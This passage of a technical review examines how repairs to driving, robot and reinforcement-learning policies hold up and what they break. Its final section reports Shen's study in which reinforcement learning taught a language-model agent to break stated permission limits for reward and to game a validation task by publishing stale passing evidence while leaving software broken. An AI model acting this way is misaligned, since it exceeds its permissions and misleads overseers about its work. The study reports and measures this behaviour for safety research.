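A pass rate averaged over all four steps would mostly reflect whichever step had the most tests, so each step needs its own pass rate. Each step also needs harmless counterparts, such as a van parked where nobody could be hidden behind it. Without them, an agent that slows down everywhere would pass. Zhou and colleagues' dry-road test, in which a repaired car steered inwards, was one such counterpart.

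One difficulty is making sure that the hazard occurs during the test, since a robot that never goes near a danger will pass without having learned to avoid it. *OopsieRecover* (2026) solved this by creating the danger deliberately. The robot learned from a single episode not to hit the steam handle of a coffee machine. In ten new scenes, an operator steered it towards the handle by remote control to check whether the correction switched on and prevented the collision. The method corrects the robot with small programs rather than retraining its network, but the same test would work for a retrained policy.

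Testing a fix at several levels of difficulty doesn't necessarily show whether it holds in unseen situations. *FailPoint-X* has five levels, ranging from small shifts of the objects to new layouts, distracting objects and reworded instructions. The training data came from all five, so success at the hardest level isn't evidence that a fix holds in a new kind of situation.

### Measuring adaptation and regression together

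The results of the varied-parameter step can be mapped to show where an agent learns something new and where it loses old skills by doing so. *Testing the Plasticity of Reinforcement Learning Based Systems* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2022) presents AlphaTest, a tool that draws such maps. It takes a trained agent, changes its environment, for example by lengthening the pole in Cart Pole, and continues training there. Biagiola and Tonella study adaptation to changed conditions, not safety repairs, but they ask the same two questions: whether the agent learns the new task, and whether it can still do the old one.

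For each changed environment, AlphaTest trains three copies of the agent. A copy has adapted if it earns at least 80% of the agent's original reward in the new environment. If it has adapted but earns less than 95% of that reward back in the original environment, it has regressed. This gives two probabilities:

$$P_A = \frac{\text{copies that adapted}}{\text{all copies}}, \qquad P_R = \frac{\text{adapted copies that regressed}}{\text{copies that adapted}}.$$

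Training at every point would take too long, so AlphaTest looks for an environment in which the agent fails to adapt, then repeatedly halves the gap between it and one in which the agent succeeds, until the two are nearly identical. After finding many such pairs along the limit, it fills in the rest of the map from the nearest tested points. The *adaptation volume* is the share of the map where $P_A$ is above one half. The *anti-regression volume* is the share of that region where $P_R$ is at most one half.

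The table shows the results of varying pole length and friction in Cart Pole, and engine force and gravity in Mountain Car. DQN is deep Q-learning.

| Task | Algorithm | Adaptation volume | Anti-regression volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | PPO | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| Cart Pole | SAC | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Cart Pole | DQN | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Mountain Car | PPO | 0.010 | 0.55 |
| Mountain Car | SAC | 0.002 | 0.82 |
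| Mountain Car | DQN | 0.004 | 0.80 |

In Mountain Car, PPO adapted to the most environments but forgot the original task in almost half of them. Someone who measured only adaptation would have chosen the algorithm that forgot most. In Cart Pole, PPO was best on both measures, so better adaptation doesn't always come with more forgetting.

The maps also show that regressions can occur in isolated patches. When DQN trained on poles between 1.20 and 1.76 units long with little friction, it forgot how to balance the original 0.5-unit pole, although training in the surrounding region did not cause this forgetting. A developer who tested a few widely spaced changes could easily miss this patch.

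AlphaTest could miss some of these patches. To save time, it skips any environment that is easier than one to which the agent has already adapted, and copies both probabilities from the harder one. This is reasonable for adaptation, but the patch in Cart Pole shows that regression doesn't rise steadily with difficulty, so the copied regression values are less reliable. In the two-parameter tests, AlphaTest skipped between 43% and 89% of the points. Its standard is also too lenient for safety, since a point counts as free of regression even if one of the three copies forgot the original task. Users can set stricter conditions, including ones based on safety instead of reward.

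### Searching again after the repair

The held-out failures all come from the old policy, so they can't reveal a fault that the repair created. The retention set can, but its random trials will probably miss a rare one. If a regression affects one scenario in 10,000, the chance of encountering it in 245 trials is about 2.4%. A search directed at the new policy is much more likely to find it. In the Walker2D experiment of He and colleagues, a new search found many failures that the known failing starts had not revealed.

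The new search should run for the same time and with the same settings as the original, so that the two failure counts are comparable. Running a different search method is also useful, because the repair may have moved the failures to situations that the first method doesn't search.

Whatever the new search finds should become part of later tests. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026), which deals with written rules for AI agents, describes this growth as

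$$S_{t+1} = S_t \cup \mathcal{F}_t,$$

where $S_t$ is the collection of regression tests before round $t$ and $\mathcal{F}_t$ contains the cases that failed in that round. *Kintsugi* (2026), a system that stores a robot's policy as editable rules, accepts a change only if it improves the target task and does not harm protected earlier cases. Some of these checks consist of only five runs. Five successes out of five rule out a failure rate above 45% with 95% confidence, which may be enough to reject a bad change early but not to call a robot safe.

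### Why a re-used test gives inflated results

A growing collection of old tests protects against known faults, but it gradually stops being evidence of how the agent will behave in new situations. One reason is that developers put failed tests into the next round of training, as Tappler and colleagues did with Mario. Reusing tests also inflates the results when none of them enter the training data, because developers use the scores to choose which version to keep.

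Suppose developers test 20 versions of a repair on the same 50 held-out failures, and each version would fix 60% of failures in deployment. Some versions will score higher than others by chance, and if the results are independent, the best will score about 73% on average. The developers keep that version and report 73%, although it is no better than the rest. Repairing the agent in several rounds, with a choice after each, inflates the score in the same way.

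Developers can test whether a fix holds in unseen situations by using separate scenarios for training, for choosing between versions and for the final test, and by using the final test only once. If its result leads to another round of repair, those scenarios become an ordinary regression test, and the next final test needs new ones.

### When the overall score misleads

Zhu and Chang (2026) followed this rule in *When Aggregate Alignment Misleads*, an audit of repaired hotel-pricing policies. A policy in their simulator is a table that sets a room price according to the time, the number of rooms left and the state of the market. Zhu and Chang used several programs to try to repair a poor policy that always charged the same price. The programs received summaries of how its prices differed from a reference policy's in 12 regions of the table, but not the reference policy's price in any particular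 situation. Zhu and Chang chose between candidate repairs on one set of episodes and tested the chosen ones once, on 5,000 other episodes.

They measured how closely each repair matched the reference policy by comparing how often each used every price $a$:

$$D_1(p,q) = \sum_a |p(a) - q(a)|.$$

The distance is 0 if the two mixes of prices are identical and 2 if they have no price in common. The table gives this distance over all episodes together, within each episode, and in the situations that the reference policy encounters. Revenue is per available room and was 108.7 for the reference policy.

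| Policy | Revenue | Distance, all episodes | Distance, within episodes | Distance, reference situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 102.8 | 1.153 | 1.153 | 1.153 |
| Direct conversion of the summaries | 107.9 | 0.485 | 0.685 | 1.108 |
| Tree search | 98.9 | 0.214 | 0.766 | 0.328 |
| Language model | 108.5 | 0.266 | 0.609 | 1.197 |

Tree search produced the best repair by two of the three distances, yet its policy earned less reward than the unrepaired one. The language model's policy earned almost as much reward as the reference policy, even though it was the furthest from that policy in the reference situations.

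In the driving example, suppose a good driver brakes at one junction in ten, always beside a van, and a badly repaired driver brakes equally often but never beside a van. Their overall mixes of actions are identical, so $D_1$ is zero, yet the badly repaired driver still hits every hidden cyclist. Comparing their actions in the situations the good driver meets is more informative, but this leaves out other situations that the repaired driver's own actions can lead to. Zhu and Chang's version of this comparison also pools the prices within each region, so errors inside a region can cancel out.

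Zhu and Chang shuffled the summaries between regions to check whether the language model was using their content. With shuffled summaries, the model's repair still had an overall distance of only 0.294, but revenue fell to 94.3. This control was limited to 200 proposals instead of 2,500, which may account for part of the drop.

The study uses one simulator and one main run of the language model, and it tests edits to a table rather than further training of a network. It measures revenue, not safety. It therefore can't show how often such disagreements occur in repaired neural networks. But one example is enough to show that measuring similarity to a trusted policy can't replace running the repaired agent and counting its failures.

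### When proof can replace sampling

For some properties, developers can prove that a repair covers every situation of a certain kind. Suppose the second input of the two-weight driver is now a number $v$ from 0 to 1 for how much of the view is blocked, and the car must brake with a probability of at least one half whenever $v \ge 0.6$. With weights of $(-3, 6)$, its score for braking is $-3 + 6v$. This is 0.6 at $v = 0.6$ and 3 at $v = 1$. Because the score follows a straight line, it is also positive everywhere in between, so these two calculations prove that the car meets the requirement for every $v$ from 0.6 to 1.

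*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) extends this idea to networks made of many straight (linear) pieces, which include most networks with the common ReLU units. (A ReLU unit passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.) Changing a weight in such a network normally changes the slope of each piece and also moves the boundaries between pieces. The method separates these effects by using two copies of the network. One copy stays fixed and determines which units are on, while the other calculates the output. If only one layer of the second copy changes, the output is a linear function of that layer's weights. The safety requirements then form a *linear program*, which standard software can solve to find the smallest change to that layer that meets all of them. To cover a whole region of inputs, the method only has to enforce the requirements at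 the corners of each piece.

One example is a network that advises an aircraft how to avoid another. The repair can guarantee that the network never advises a turn towards the other aircraft when the two are within a certain distance. Random testing could only make such advice seem unlikely.

Developers can use proof instead of sampling if they can state the requirement mathematically, describe the region containing all the relevant inputs, and check all of it with the computing power they have. Sotoudeh and Thakur calculate the pieces for regions with one or two dimensions, such as all the images between a clear photograph and a foggy one. Their guarantee covers the network's output for each input, not what happens over a whole run. To prove that a car never collides, developers also need a reliable model of how the car and its surroundings move, as Kresse and colleagues had for their simple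 car-following task.

The smallest change in weights does not guarantee the smallest change in behaviour, so a retention test is still necessary outside the proven region. For a car that sees through cameras, even defining that region is hard, because there is no simple mathematical description of every image in which a van could hide a cyclist.

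## What happened when driving and robot policies were repaired?

It is rarely possible to prove that a repair worked in cars and robots that rely on cameras, so the evidence comes from test runs, mostly in simulation. Wei and colleagues give the fullest account of what a repair fixed and what it broke. Their method, CounterPlay, retries failed drives in a different driving style.

### Retrying a failed drive

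The old policy had learned by *self-play*, in which copies of one policy control all the cars in simulated traffic. It also receives a set of preferences as input, such as how much to value safety and which speed to aim for, so the same network can drive cautiously or aggressively. During the repair, ordinary self-play continues on 80,000 recorded road scenes. When a car collides, leaves the road or runs out of time, the program looks for a correction:

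1. It goes back to an earlier moment. The program has saved the simulation every half second, together with the policy's estimate $V$ of the return. It takes the highest estimate in the seconds before the failure and the estimate at the failure, and sets a threshold halfway between them. It then returns to the latest saved moment at or above this threshold. If the estimate fell from 0.8 to 0.2, the retry starts at the last saved moment when it was at least 0.5.
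2. It drives on from there in the original style and in five styles from cautious to aggressive. The other cars keep their own styles and react. All these runs share the same random draws, so differences between them are less likely to be luck.
3. It looks for a retry that reaches the goal in time without a collision or leaving the road. It rejects any retry in which another vehicle crashes or leaves the road when it didn't in the original style, or does so earlier.
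4. It repeats the best retry and the original drive with new random draws. The retry must succeed again, still without harming anyone else. Of the retries that got this far, 88% passed.
5. It trains the policy, set to the style it will use after deployment, to match the action probabilities behind the successful retry.

The training loss combines this imitation with ordinary self-play:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Bigl[\frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\bar{p}_t \,\|\, p_{\theta,t}\bigr)\Bigr].$$

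Here $\tau$ is a verified retry, $|\tau|$ is its number of steps, $\bar{p}_t$ gives the action probabilities used for the retry at step $t$, and $p_{\theta,t}$ gives those of the policy being trained. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.5. The first term keeps ordinary traffic in the training data, much as rehearsal does. The search for retries used 27% of the one-billion-step budget.

### What the repair fixed and what it broke

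Wei and colleagues tested the result on 1,000 held-out tasks in which road users interact a lot. They ran each task in eight kinds of traffic, for a total of 8,000 runs. The table groups these runs by how they ended under the old policy. The last two columns give the share of each group that, after further training, reached the goal without colliding or leaving the road.

| Outcome under the old policy | Share of runs | After continued self-play | After CounterPlay |
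|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 68.4% | 96.3% | 95.1% |
| Ran out of time | 23.1% | 4.9% | 45.9% |
| Collision, own fault | 3.8% | 30.0% | 38.9% |
| Collision, not at fault | 4.5% | 9.3% | 38.0% |
| Left the road | 0.2% | 33.3% | 40.7% |

Multiplying the columns gives each method's effect across all runs. CounterPlay repaired 13.9% of runs and had new failures in 3.4%. Continued self-play repaired 2.8% and had new failures in 2.5%, so its gains and losses almost cancelled out. On 1,000 randomly chosen tasks, CounterPlay repaired 15.1% of runs and had new failures in 2.1%, compared with 2.5% and 0.6% for continued self-play.

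About three quarters of the repaired runs in the first test had previously run out of time. The safety results are weaker. The share of runs with an at-fault collision fell from 3.75% to 2.57%, but continued self-play reduced it further, to 2.17%. A car that used to crash and now waits until time runs out has become safer, but the table doesn't count it as repaired.

The repair also caused some collisions. Unrepaired at-fault collisions could account for at most 2.3% of all runs, so the other 0.3% or so must be collisions that the old policy had not caused. That difference is about as large as the variation between training runs. Wei and colleagues don't report how the newly failed runs ended.

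CounterPlay reduced the overall failure rate despite a 4.9% regression rate because the old policy failed so often. It repaired 44% of the old failures, so by the break-even formula in the previous section, any regression rate below about 20% would have reduced overall failures. With the same repair rate, the limit for a policy that fails in only 1% of scenarios would be 0.4%, so a 4.9% regression rate would add more failures than the repair removed.

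### Did the car simply become more aggressive?

A car that waits too long will finish more tasks if it drives more aggressively. To test whether this explains the gains, Wei and colleagues changed the style setting of each policy without further training. They also trained another copy to imitate the old policy's aggressive style everywhere, without searching for failures. The score is zero for a failed task and otherwise depends on comfort and lane-keeping.

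| Policy | Normal style: score | Normal style: at-fault collisions | Aggressive style: score | Aggressive style: at-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 58.5 | 3.75% | 69.9 | 4.38% |
| Continued self-play | 58.7 | 2.17% | 69.5 | 3.12% |
| Imitation of aggressive style | 65.4 | 4.46% | 66.2 | 5.08% |
| CounterPlay | 66.6 | 2.57% | 73.6 | 1.92% |

Switching the old policy to its aggressive setting raised the score more than the repair did in normal style, without further training, but it also caused more collisions. Imitating the aggressive style gave most of CounterPlay's gain in score, again with more collisions. The search for verified retries therefore mattered mainly because it let the car wait less without crashing more. Wei and colleagues report the shares of repaired and newly failed runs only for CounterPlay and continued self-play, so their regressions can't be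 compared directly with those of the aggressive versions.

### Which parts of the method mattered?

Changing the driving style had the largest effect. When retries kept the style of the failed drive, the score dropped from 66.6 to 59.8, close to the result of continued self-play. A policy that always waits at a junction will usually wait again, so it produces few corrections to learn from. Most of the gain again came from the aggressive style. Aggressive retries alone gave a score of 65.8 and an at-fault collision rate of 3.06%, while cautious retries alone gave a score of 57.0, below the unrepaired policy's score.

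Training the policy on the same successful retries with ordinary reinforcement learning gave a score of 61.4, five points less than training it to match their action probabilities. Choosing retries by reward instead of by task success and safety gave 63.4, partly because each style has its own reward.

Starting every retry at a fixed time before the failure gave scores of 62.8 for one second, 65.2 for three seconds and 64.6 for five. Using the value estimate to choose the starting point was only slightly better than always going back three seconds. Leaving out the second run with new random draws barely changed the score, at 66.2, but raised the at-fault collision rate from 2.57% to 3.1%.

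The experiments repaired only one base policy, and the tests didn't measure what happened to other vehicles around the repaired car. The program rejected retries that harmed others, but it is unknown whether the policy learned to avoid harming them.

### Learning from human takeovers

CounterPlay finds failures in simulation. On real roads, a safety driver usually takes over before a crash. The takeover shows when the driver lost confidence, but the mistake may have begun earlier, and sometimes there was no mistake. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRARL*, try to find the cause first. (They are a different team from the one behind the icy roundabout test.)

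The method trains a model on the road users that the driving policy met in its original training. For every road user in the recording, the model generates 1,000 possible positions one second ahead. If the model gives the true position a probability below 0.01%, the program treats the behaviour as unfamiliar to the policy and marks the first such moment as the start of the takeover's cause. If nobody behaved in an unfamiliar way, the program discards the takeover. In a test on 2,400 moments of normal driving, which stood in for takeovers without a cause, it discarded 92.5%.

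The program then rebuilds the scene in a simulator. Suppose a pedestrian was expected to yield but suddenly ran across the road. In some training episodes, the simulated pedestrian follows the recording until the run is over and only then reacts to the car. In others, the pedestrian follows the recording until just before the run, then starts reacting to the car and will probably yield. The policy practises both the dangerous case and a harmless one that begins the same way, which should discourage it from braking for everyone.

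Zhou, Zhang and their team examined 2,843 takeovers from road tests in Beijing and Guangzhou. They rebuilt 100 cases in which a pedestrian or cyclist rushed across the road and 100 in which a vehicle overtook and cut in. They trained on at most five cases of each kind and tested on all 100. The table compares DRARL with training on exact replays and with a version that picked the start of the cause at random.

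| Training | Rushing across: collided | Rushing across: passed | Cutting in: collided | Cutting in: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replays | 45% | 55% | 42% | 58% |
| Random start of cause | 12% | 49% | 35% | 50% |
| DRARL | 0% | 82% | 6% | 81% |

The five training cases of people rushing across can't explain this result, because the policy must also have passed at least 77 of the other 95 cases. But the new cases were of the same kind as the training cases and used the map from the original training, so they tested the policy on varied parameters rather than on new places or hazards.

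The car got stuck in the remaining runs, 18% for people rushing across and 13% for cut-ins. Cars trained on exact replays never got stuck, so some of DRARL's safety came from extra caution. The results table has no row for the original policy, and there is no test of general driving. The results therefore show that DRARL beats the other ways of training on these cases, but not how much it improved the original policy or what that policy forgot.

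The timing result agrees with CounterPlay's. The policy hardly improved when training started at the moment of the takeover, because by then it was too late to correct the mistake. But starting earlier didn't always improve the policy more.

### When more data from takeovers isn't enough

In *DTCCL*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) repaired a policy for driving buses on fixed routes. The policy had learned by imitation from about a million examples of human driving. They replayed recorded takeovers in simulation and kept 756 cases in which the policy consistently failed.

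For each case, the program creates a safe variant and an unsafe one. A safe variant might shift the bus slightly or remove a distant car that doesn't affect the decision. An unsafe variant might insert a braking vehicle ahead or push the bus towards a collision. The network turns the original scene and the two variants into lists of numbers, $z$, $z^+$ and $z^-$, and training reduces the loss

$$L_{\text{CL}} = -\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(z,z^+)/\kappa}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(z,z^+)/\kappa} + e^{\mathrm{sim}(z,z^-)/\kappa}},$$

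where $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how similar two lists are and $\kappa$ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences. This moves the safe variant closer to the original inside the network and the unsafe one further away. The policy also imitates the human driver's corrections, and another term keeps it near its previous version.

On more than 2,500 scenes from past takeovers, the overall driving score rose from 44.6 to 69.7. Training directly on the takeovers reached 51.5, and adding only the safe variants reached 51.2. The improvement over direct retraining is 48.6% according to the paper's abstract, but 35% according to the scores in its results table. The improvement over the original policy is 56%, so that comparison doesn't explain the abstract's figure either.

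Safety improved less than the score did. The share of scenes without a collision rose from 94.6% to 96.5%, so about a third fewer scenes had a collision. Direct retraining didn't reduce collisions. Much of the higher score comes from progress along the route, which rose from 41 to 75 out of 100, and from a longer time margin before possible collisions.

Yang and colleagues don't state whether the 756 training cases are among the 2,500 test scenes. If they are, up to 30% of the test repeats the repair set. The procedure includes a check on ordinary driving before each new version goes into service, but the paper reports no scores from this check, so the regression rate is unknown.

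### Rebuilding failures from driving logs

Takeovers are rare, so other researchers look for failures in ordinary driving logs. *World Engine* (2026) describes a system that runs a camera-based policy on recorded scenes and selects those where the policy's planned path collides or leaves the road. The system rebuilds these scenes as realistic 3D simulations and varies how the other traffic behaves. It then trains the policy with reinforcement learning on both simulated drives and original recordings, with a KL penalty for moving away from the old policy.

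The researchers used nuPlan, a public collection of driving recordings, and tested on scenes that were not used in the policy's original training. The first two columns in the table show *open-loop* tests, which score the car's planned path without letting it change what happens next. The other two show *closed-loop* tests, in which the car drives for four seconds in simulation and has to deal with the results of its own actions. Success means the car doesn't collide or leave the road.

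| Further training | Common scenes: plan score | Rare scenes: plan score | Rare scenes: success | Rare scenes: progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 47.1 | 73.7% | 46.7 |
| Common recordings | 87.7 | 49.4 | 69.6% | 51.0 |
| Rare recordings | 88.5 | 59.2 | 73.4% | 51.9 |
| Synthetic replays of rare scenes | 82.6 | 62.7 | 87.2% | 32.5 |
| Simulated drives, no added traffic variation | 88.5 | 61.9 | 78.0% | 56.7 |
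| Full World Engine | 89.0 | 59.8 | 88.9% | 47.7 |

The full system reduced failures on rare scenes from 26.3% to 11.1%. Training on recordings of rare scenes improved the plan score by twelve points but left the success rate unchanged, so open-loop tests alone would have made the repair look successful. Synthetic replays prevented nearly as many failures as the full system, but the car made much less progress and its plans for common scenes got worse.

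The evidence that the repair preserved ordinary driving is weak. The full system's score improved on the common scenes, which serve as the retention test, but that test is open-loop, and the results for rare recordings show that a better plan score can be a poor measure of actual driving.

The same system repaired a policy for Huawei's driver-assistance software. The company's figures come from internal simulations and were published as percentages without the underlying counts. Collisions fell by 45.5% in 643 tests with vehicles cutting in. Collisions with pedestrians and cyclists fell by 15.8% in 1,206 tests with other rare interactions, and collisions with moving objects fell by 13.2% in 10,986 common scenes. The common scenes provide a closed-loop test of ordinary driving, which the public benchmark lacks, but the repair could still have caused new failures even though total collisions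 fell.

On about 200 kilometres of road in Shanghai, the car needed one intervention with the old policy and none with the repaired policy. This is too little driving to show an improvement. A policy that needs an intervention every 200 kilometres on average would still complete that distance without one about 37% of the time.

*World Engine* reports only one round of repair. In the public experiments, further rounds tended to make the policy unstable, perhaps because, at 58 million weights, it was too small to learn more corrections.

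### Repairing in several rounds

*Learning from Mistakes* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents R²LPL, a method designed for repeated repairs. The driving policy chooses among 4,096 possible paths for the next four seconds. After a test drive, R²LPL examines the moments before a collision, a near miss or a poorly timed decision to wait or go. At each moment, it scores up to 1,024 of the paths by fixed rules for safety, progress and comfort. If no path is acceptable, it discards the moment as unrecoverable. Otherwise, it uses the best paths as training targets.

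The choice of target also depends on how far the car has strayed from the human driver's recorded route. Near that route, the human's behaviour counts for 80% of a path's score. Far from it, only the rules count, because the recording no longer fits the situation.

To retain earlier repairs, the program keeps up to 4,096 old corrections, spread across types of scene and mistake, and trains on them alongside the new ones. It preserves the policy's earlier scores for the alternative paths. To protect ordinary behaviour, it also trains on a share of the original human driving.

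Gong and colleagues report state-of-the-art scores on nuPlan after a few rounds of repair. However, for each set of benchmark scenes, they collected the mistakes and trained the policy on the same scenes they used for scoring, so these are results on the repair set. The only new element is a second test in which the other cars react to the policy instead of following their recorded paths. This test shows whether the repair still works when traffic behaves differently, but the roads and starting situations are the same as in training.

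The gain was much smaller in a test that separated training and test scenes more strictly, by taking them from different recording periods or different maps. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) reports on a driving policy that trained on 1,121 generated dangerous scenes. Its failure rate on held-out dangerous scenes fell from 36.8% to 34.0%. On scenes from another generator, the rate fell by 1.9 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 0.1 to 3.7. The researchers tested each of three trained copies only once, and the test also included the harmless originals from which the dangerous scenes were made.

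Strict separation may not have caused the smaller gain, since the policies, scenes and training methods also differ. But the training scenes clearly mattered in the same study. Training on 101 scenes from a comparison method, repeated to make up the same share of the data, increased failures. Training on the 1,121 scenes led to a failure rate 11 points lower than training on those 101.

### Steering a robot instead of retraining it

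*OopsieRecover* leaves the policy's weights unchanged, as DeFIX did by freezing its driving network. A person takes control when the robot is about to fail, demonstrates a correction and describes it in words. A vision-language model uses the demonstration and description to write a short program. One part of the program decides when the correction applies, and another scores each possible movement, for example by penalising those that tilt a mug. If the program does not score the person's correction as better than the robot's behaviour just before the takeover, the model revises the program.

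When a similar situation occurs, the robot's original policy generates several possible movements. The system predicts where each would move the relevant objects and chooses the movement with the lowest penalty.

The researchers compared steering with fine-tuning the same policy on human corrections. In 25 held-out scenes of a coffee-mug task, the steered robot succeeded in 84% after eight corrections and the fine-tuned robot in 28%. The fine-tuned robot had the same number of corrections according to the paper's text, but three times as many according to the figure caption. It received corrections in batches of ten, so it can't have had exactly eight.

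Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 21 successes and 7. The comparison shows that fine-tuning on a handful of demonstrations can fail to generalize. Tests on three simulated tasks support this. Fine-tuning raised success by 40% when the robot started exactly where a person had corrected it, but didn't help when the objects had moved or the scene was new.

This comparison doesn't show that fine-tuning in general is worse than steering, because the fine-tuned baseline learned only by imitation, with no reinforcement learning and no search for further solutions. The steered robot also had more information, including the spoken explanation and, in simulation, the simulator's own physics for predicting movements. On real robots, where it used a simpler prediction, it averaged 61.0% task progress, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. At the middle level of difficulty,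 with objects in new positions, its lead over the unmodified policy was not statistically significant.

Steering can also fail if none of the proposed movements solves the problem, whereas retraining can teach new ones. The researchers suggest combining the two by retraining on steered runs. This would provide many more examples than a person could demonstrate, and a policy fine-tuned on them might do much better than 28%.

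### Which studies measured all three demands?

The table shows which of the three demands on a repair each study tested.

| Study | Failures used in training | New failures of the same kind | Earlier behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Not reported | Yes | Yes |
| Zhou and colleagues, DRARL | Mixed with new cases | Yes, on the same map | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Possibly mixed with new cases | Possibly mixed with old cases | No scores |
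| *World Engine* | Not reported | Yes | Plans only, except in company tests |
| Gong and colleagues | Yes | Same scenes, new traffic behaviour | Within the overall score |
| *OopsieRecover* | Yes | Yes | No |

None of the six studies separately measured success on the failures used for training, success on held-out failures, and retention of earlier skills. Wei and colleagues came closest, and would only need to run the repaired policy again on the failures it trained on. If it passes nearly all of those but only 44% of the held-out ones, it has learned many particular scenes. If it passes about 44% of both, the corrections carry over well, and the remaining failures need better training rather than more variety. *OopsieRecover* lacks only the retention test. That test is necessary even with frozen weights, because a correction can switch on at the wrong moment.

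## Do repairs to language-model agents hold in new situations?

A language-model agent acts by writing text and calling tools, such as a browser, a payment service or a program that runs code. A scenario for such an agent is a task with its instructions and permissions. The same tool call can be correct under one permission and a violation under another, whereas a car that hits a cyclist has failed whatever its instructions were. For example, sending 17 requests to a paid service is acceptable if the agent may send 20, but a breach if it may send only 10. A repair that only taught the agent to send fewer requests would make it less useful under the wider permission, so the agent has to learn to follow the limit it is given.

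Agents can also fail by gaming a test. An agent asked to repair software until it passes a check might publish an old passing report and leave the software broken.

### How task reward taught an agent to break rules

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built tasks in which breaking a rule pays. Each task can be completed within the rules, but some run outside them earns more reward than any run inside them:

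$$\max_{\tau \in C} V(\tau) < \max_{\tau \notin C} V(\tau),$$

where $\tau$ is a run, $V$ its reward and $C$ the set of runs that follow the rules. A *profitable violation* is a run that breaks a rule and earns more than the best compliant run could. An agent can also break a rule without gaining that much, so the count of profitable violations understates how often it disobeys.

Three kinds of task matter most here. In the API tasks, the agent completes jobs by computing locally or sending requests to an external service, up to a stated limit. In Allocation, it spends a limited budget over several periods. In Validation, it repairs a piece of software and publishes evidence that the repair works. The instructions always state the rules.

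Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-weight language model, by reinforcement learning that scores attempts in groups. One copy received only the task reward, and another also received a penalty for violations. The table compares the two copies and the starting model on the API tasks. Work is scored from 0 to 1.

| | Starting model | Task reward only | Task reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
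| Runs that broke a rule | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Runs with a profitable violation | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Useful work, tight limit | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Useful work, wide limit | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

When trained with task reward alone, the agent got steadily better at its tasks but broke rules far more often. A developer who checked only task performance would have missed this. Some of these violations were new behaviour. On nine tasks where the starting model had broken no rules in 36 runs, the trained agent broke a rule in 32 runs.

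On Validation, the reported score rose while the agent's actual work got much worse. With wide permission, the measure of actual repairs fell from 0.926 to 0.208. With tight permission, the number of violations in 48 runs rose from 1 to 48.

Adding ordinary tasks to the training data slowed this down but didn't prevent it. The other tasks still rewarded breaking the rules. When only a quarter of the training runs rewarded violations, 18.8% of test runs on the API tasks contained a rewarded violation early in training, compared with 81.3% when all training runs did. With longer training, the 18.8% rose to 97.9%.

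### Preventing violations and repairing them

The safety training changes only the reward. If $I(\tau)$ is 1 when a run contains any violation and 0 otherwise, the agent receives

$$R_{\text{task}}(\tau) - \lambda\, I(\tau), \qquad \lambda = 1.$$

The check covers the whole history of the run, so the agent can't escape the penalty by tidying up after a violation. The agent has to find compliant runs by itself, without demonstrations. The best compliant run earns the most overall if $\lambda$ is larger than the best rule-breaking run's advantage over it before the penalty. In one of Shen's tasks, the best compliant run earns 0.87, and a run that breaks the rules earns 0.91 without the penalty and −0.09 with it.

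Shen achieved the low violation rates in the table through prevention, adding this penalty from the start, before the agent had learned to profit from violations. Shen also tried a repair, which continued training from an agent that had already learned the violations. The next table shows how many of 48 runs had any violation. The Workshop tasks are the Allocation tasks set in a different scenario.

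| Task | More training on task reward | More training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation | 43 | 31 |
| API | 44 | 34 |
| Workshop | 46 | 35 |

The repaired agent still broke a rule in 65% to 73% of runs, so repair was much less effective than prevention. The agent did almost as much useful work as before on the API tasks and more on the other two.

One possible explanation, which Shen doesn't test, is that scoring against the group's average cancels any penalty shared by every attempt in the group. If an agent breaks a rule in 44 of 48 runs and each group contains eight independent attempts, about half of the groups contain no compliant attempt. In those groups, training still favours whichever violation earns the most reward. The starting model broke rules much less often, so nearly every group contained a compliant run to learn from. The car that never slows for vans also lacks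 compliant runs to learn from, and demonstrations might help here too.

### How far did the safety training carry over?

Shen's tests in new situations use agents trained with the penalty from the start, so they show how far prevention generalises and provide less evidence about repair. The table shows the share of runs with at least one violation, with the tests ordered from most to least similar to the training tasks. The agents in the first four rows were trained on API and Allocation tasks, and those in the last row only on Validation tasks.

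| Test | Starting model | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| API tasks, one limit for all accounts | 27% | 75% | 8% |
| API tasks, separate limit for each account | 34% | 81% | 16% |
| Release tasks, rules for evidence change midway | 33% | 47% | 11% |
| Release tasks, outside permissions change too | 58% | 55% | 44% |
| New Allocation tasks, after Validation training | 63% | 74% | 63% |

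The agent with the penalty rarely committed profitable violations when the rule's wording and limit changed. On 24 new API tasks, Shen combined three tight limits, including zero, with two wordings of the rule and ran each combination 48 times. In these 288 runs, the starting model committed 10 profitable violations, the agent with only the task reward committed 135, and the agent with the penalty committed one. When the limit was wide, the agent with the penalty did more useful work than the starting model (0.981 compared with 0.750), so it had not simply learned to avoid the external service.

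The second row used a new rule that gave each account its own limit. All accounts had shared one limit during training, so the agent could now break the rule even when its total across accounts was allowed. Profitable violations remained rare, at three in 96 runs, but 15 runs broke the rule in some way.

The release tasks require the agent to publish finished work with current evidence and approval. In one example, the owner changes the rule for testing sensor data and withdraws an earlier approval, although the work is still correct. The agent trained on task reward publishes with the old approval. The agent with the penalty runs the new test, obtains a new approval and publishes. On 32 such tasks, the agent with the penalty finished without a violation in 89.1% of runs, compared with 53.1% for the other agent, and both did all the useful work. When permission to use an outside vendor also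 changed during the task, the advantage shrank to 11 percentage points.

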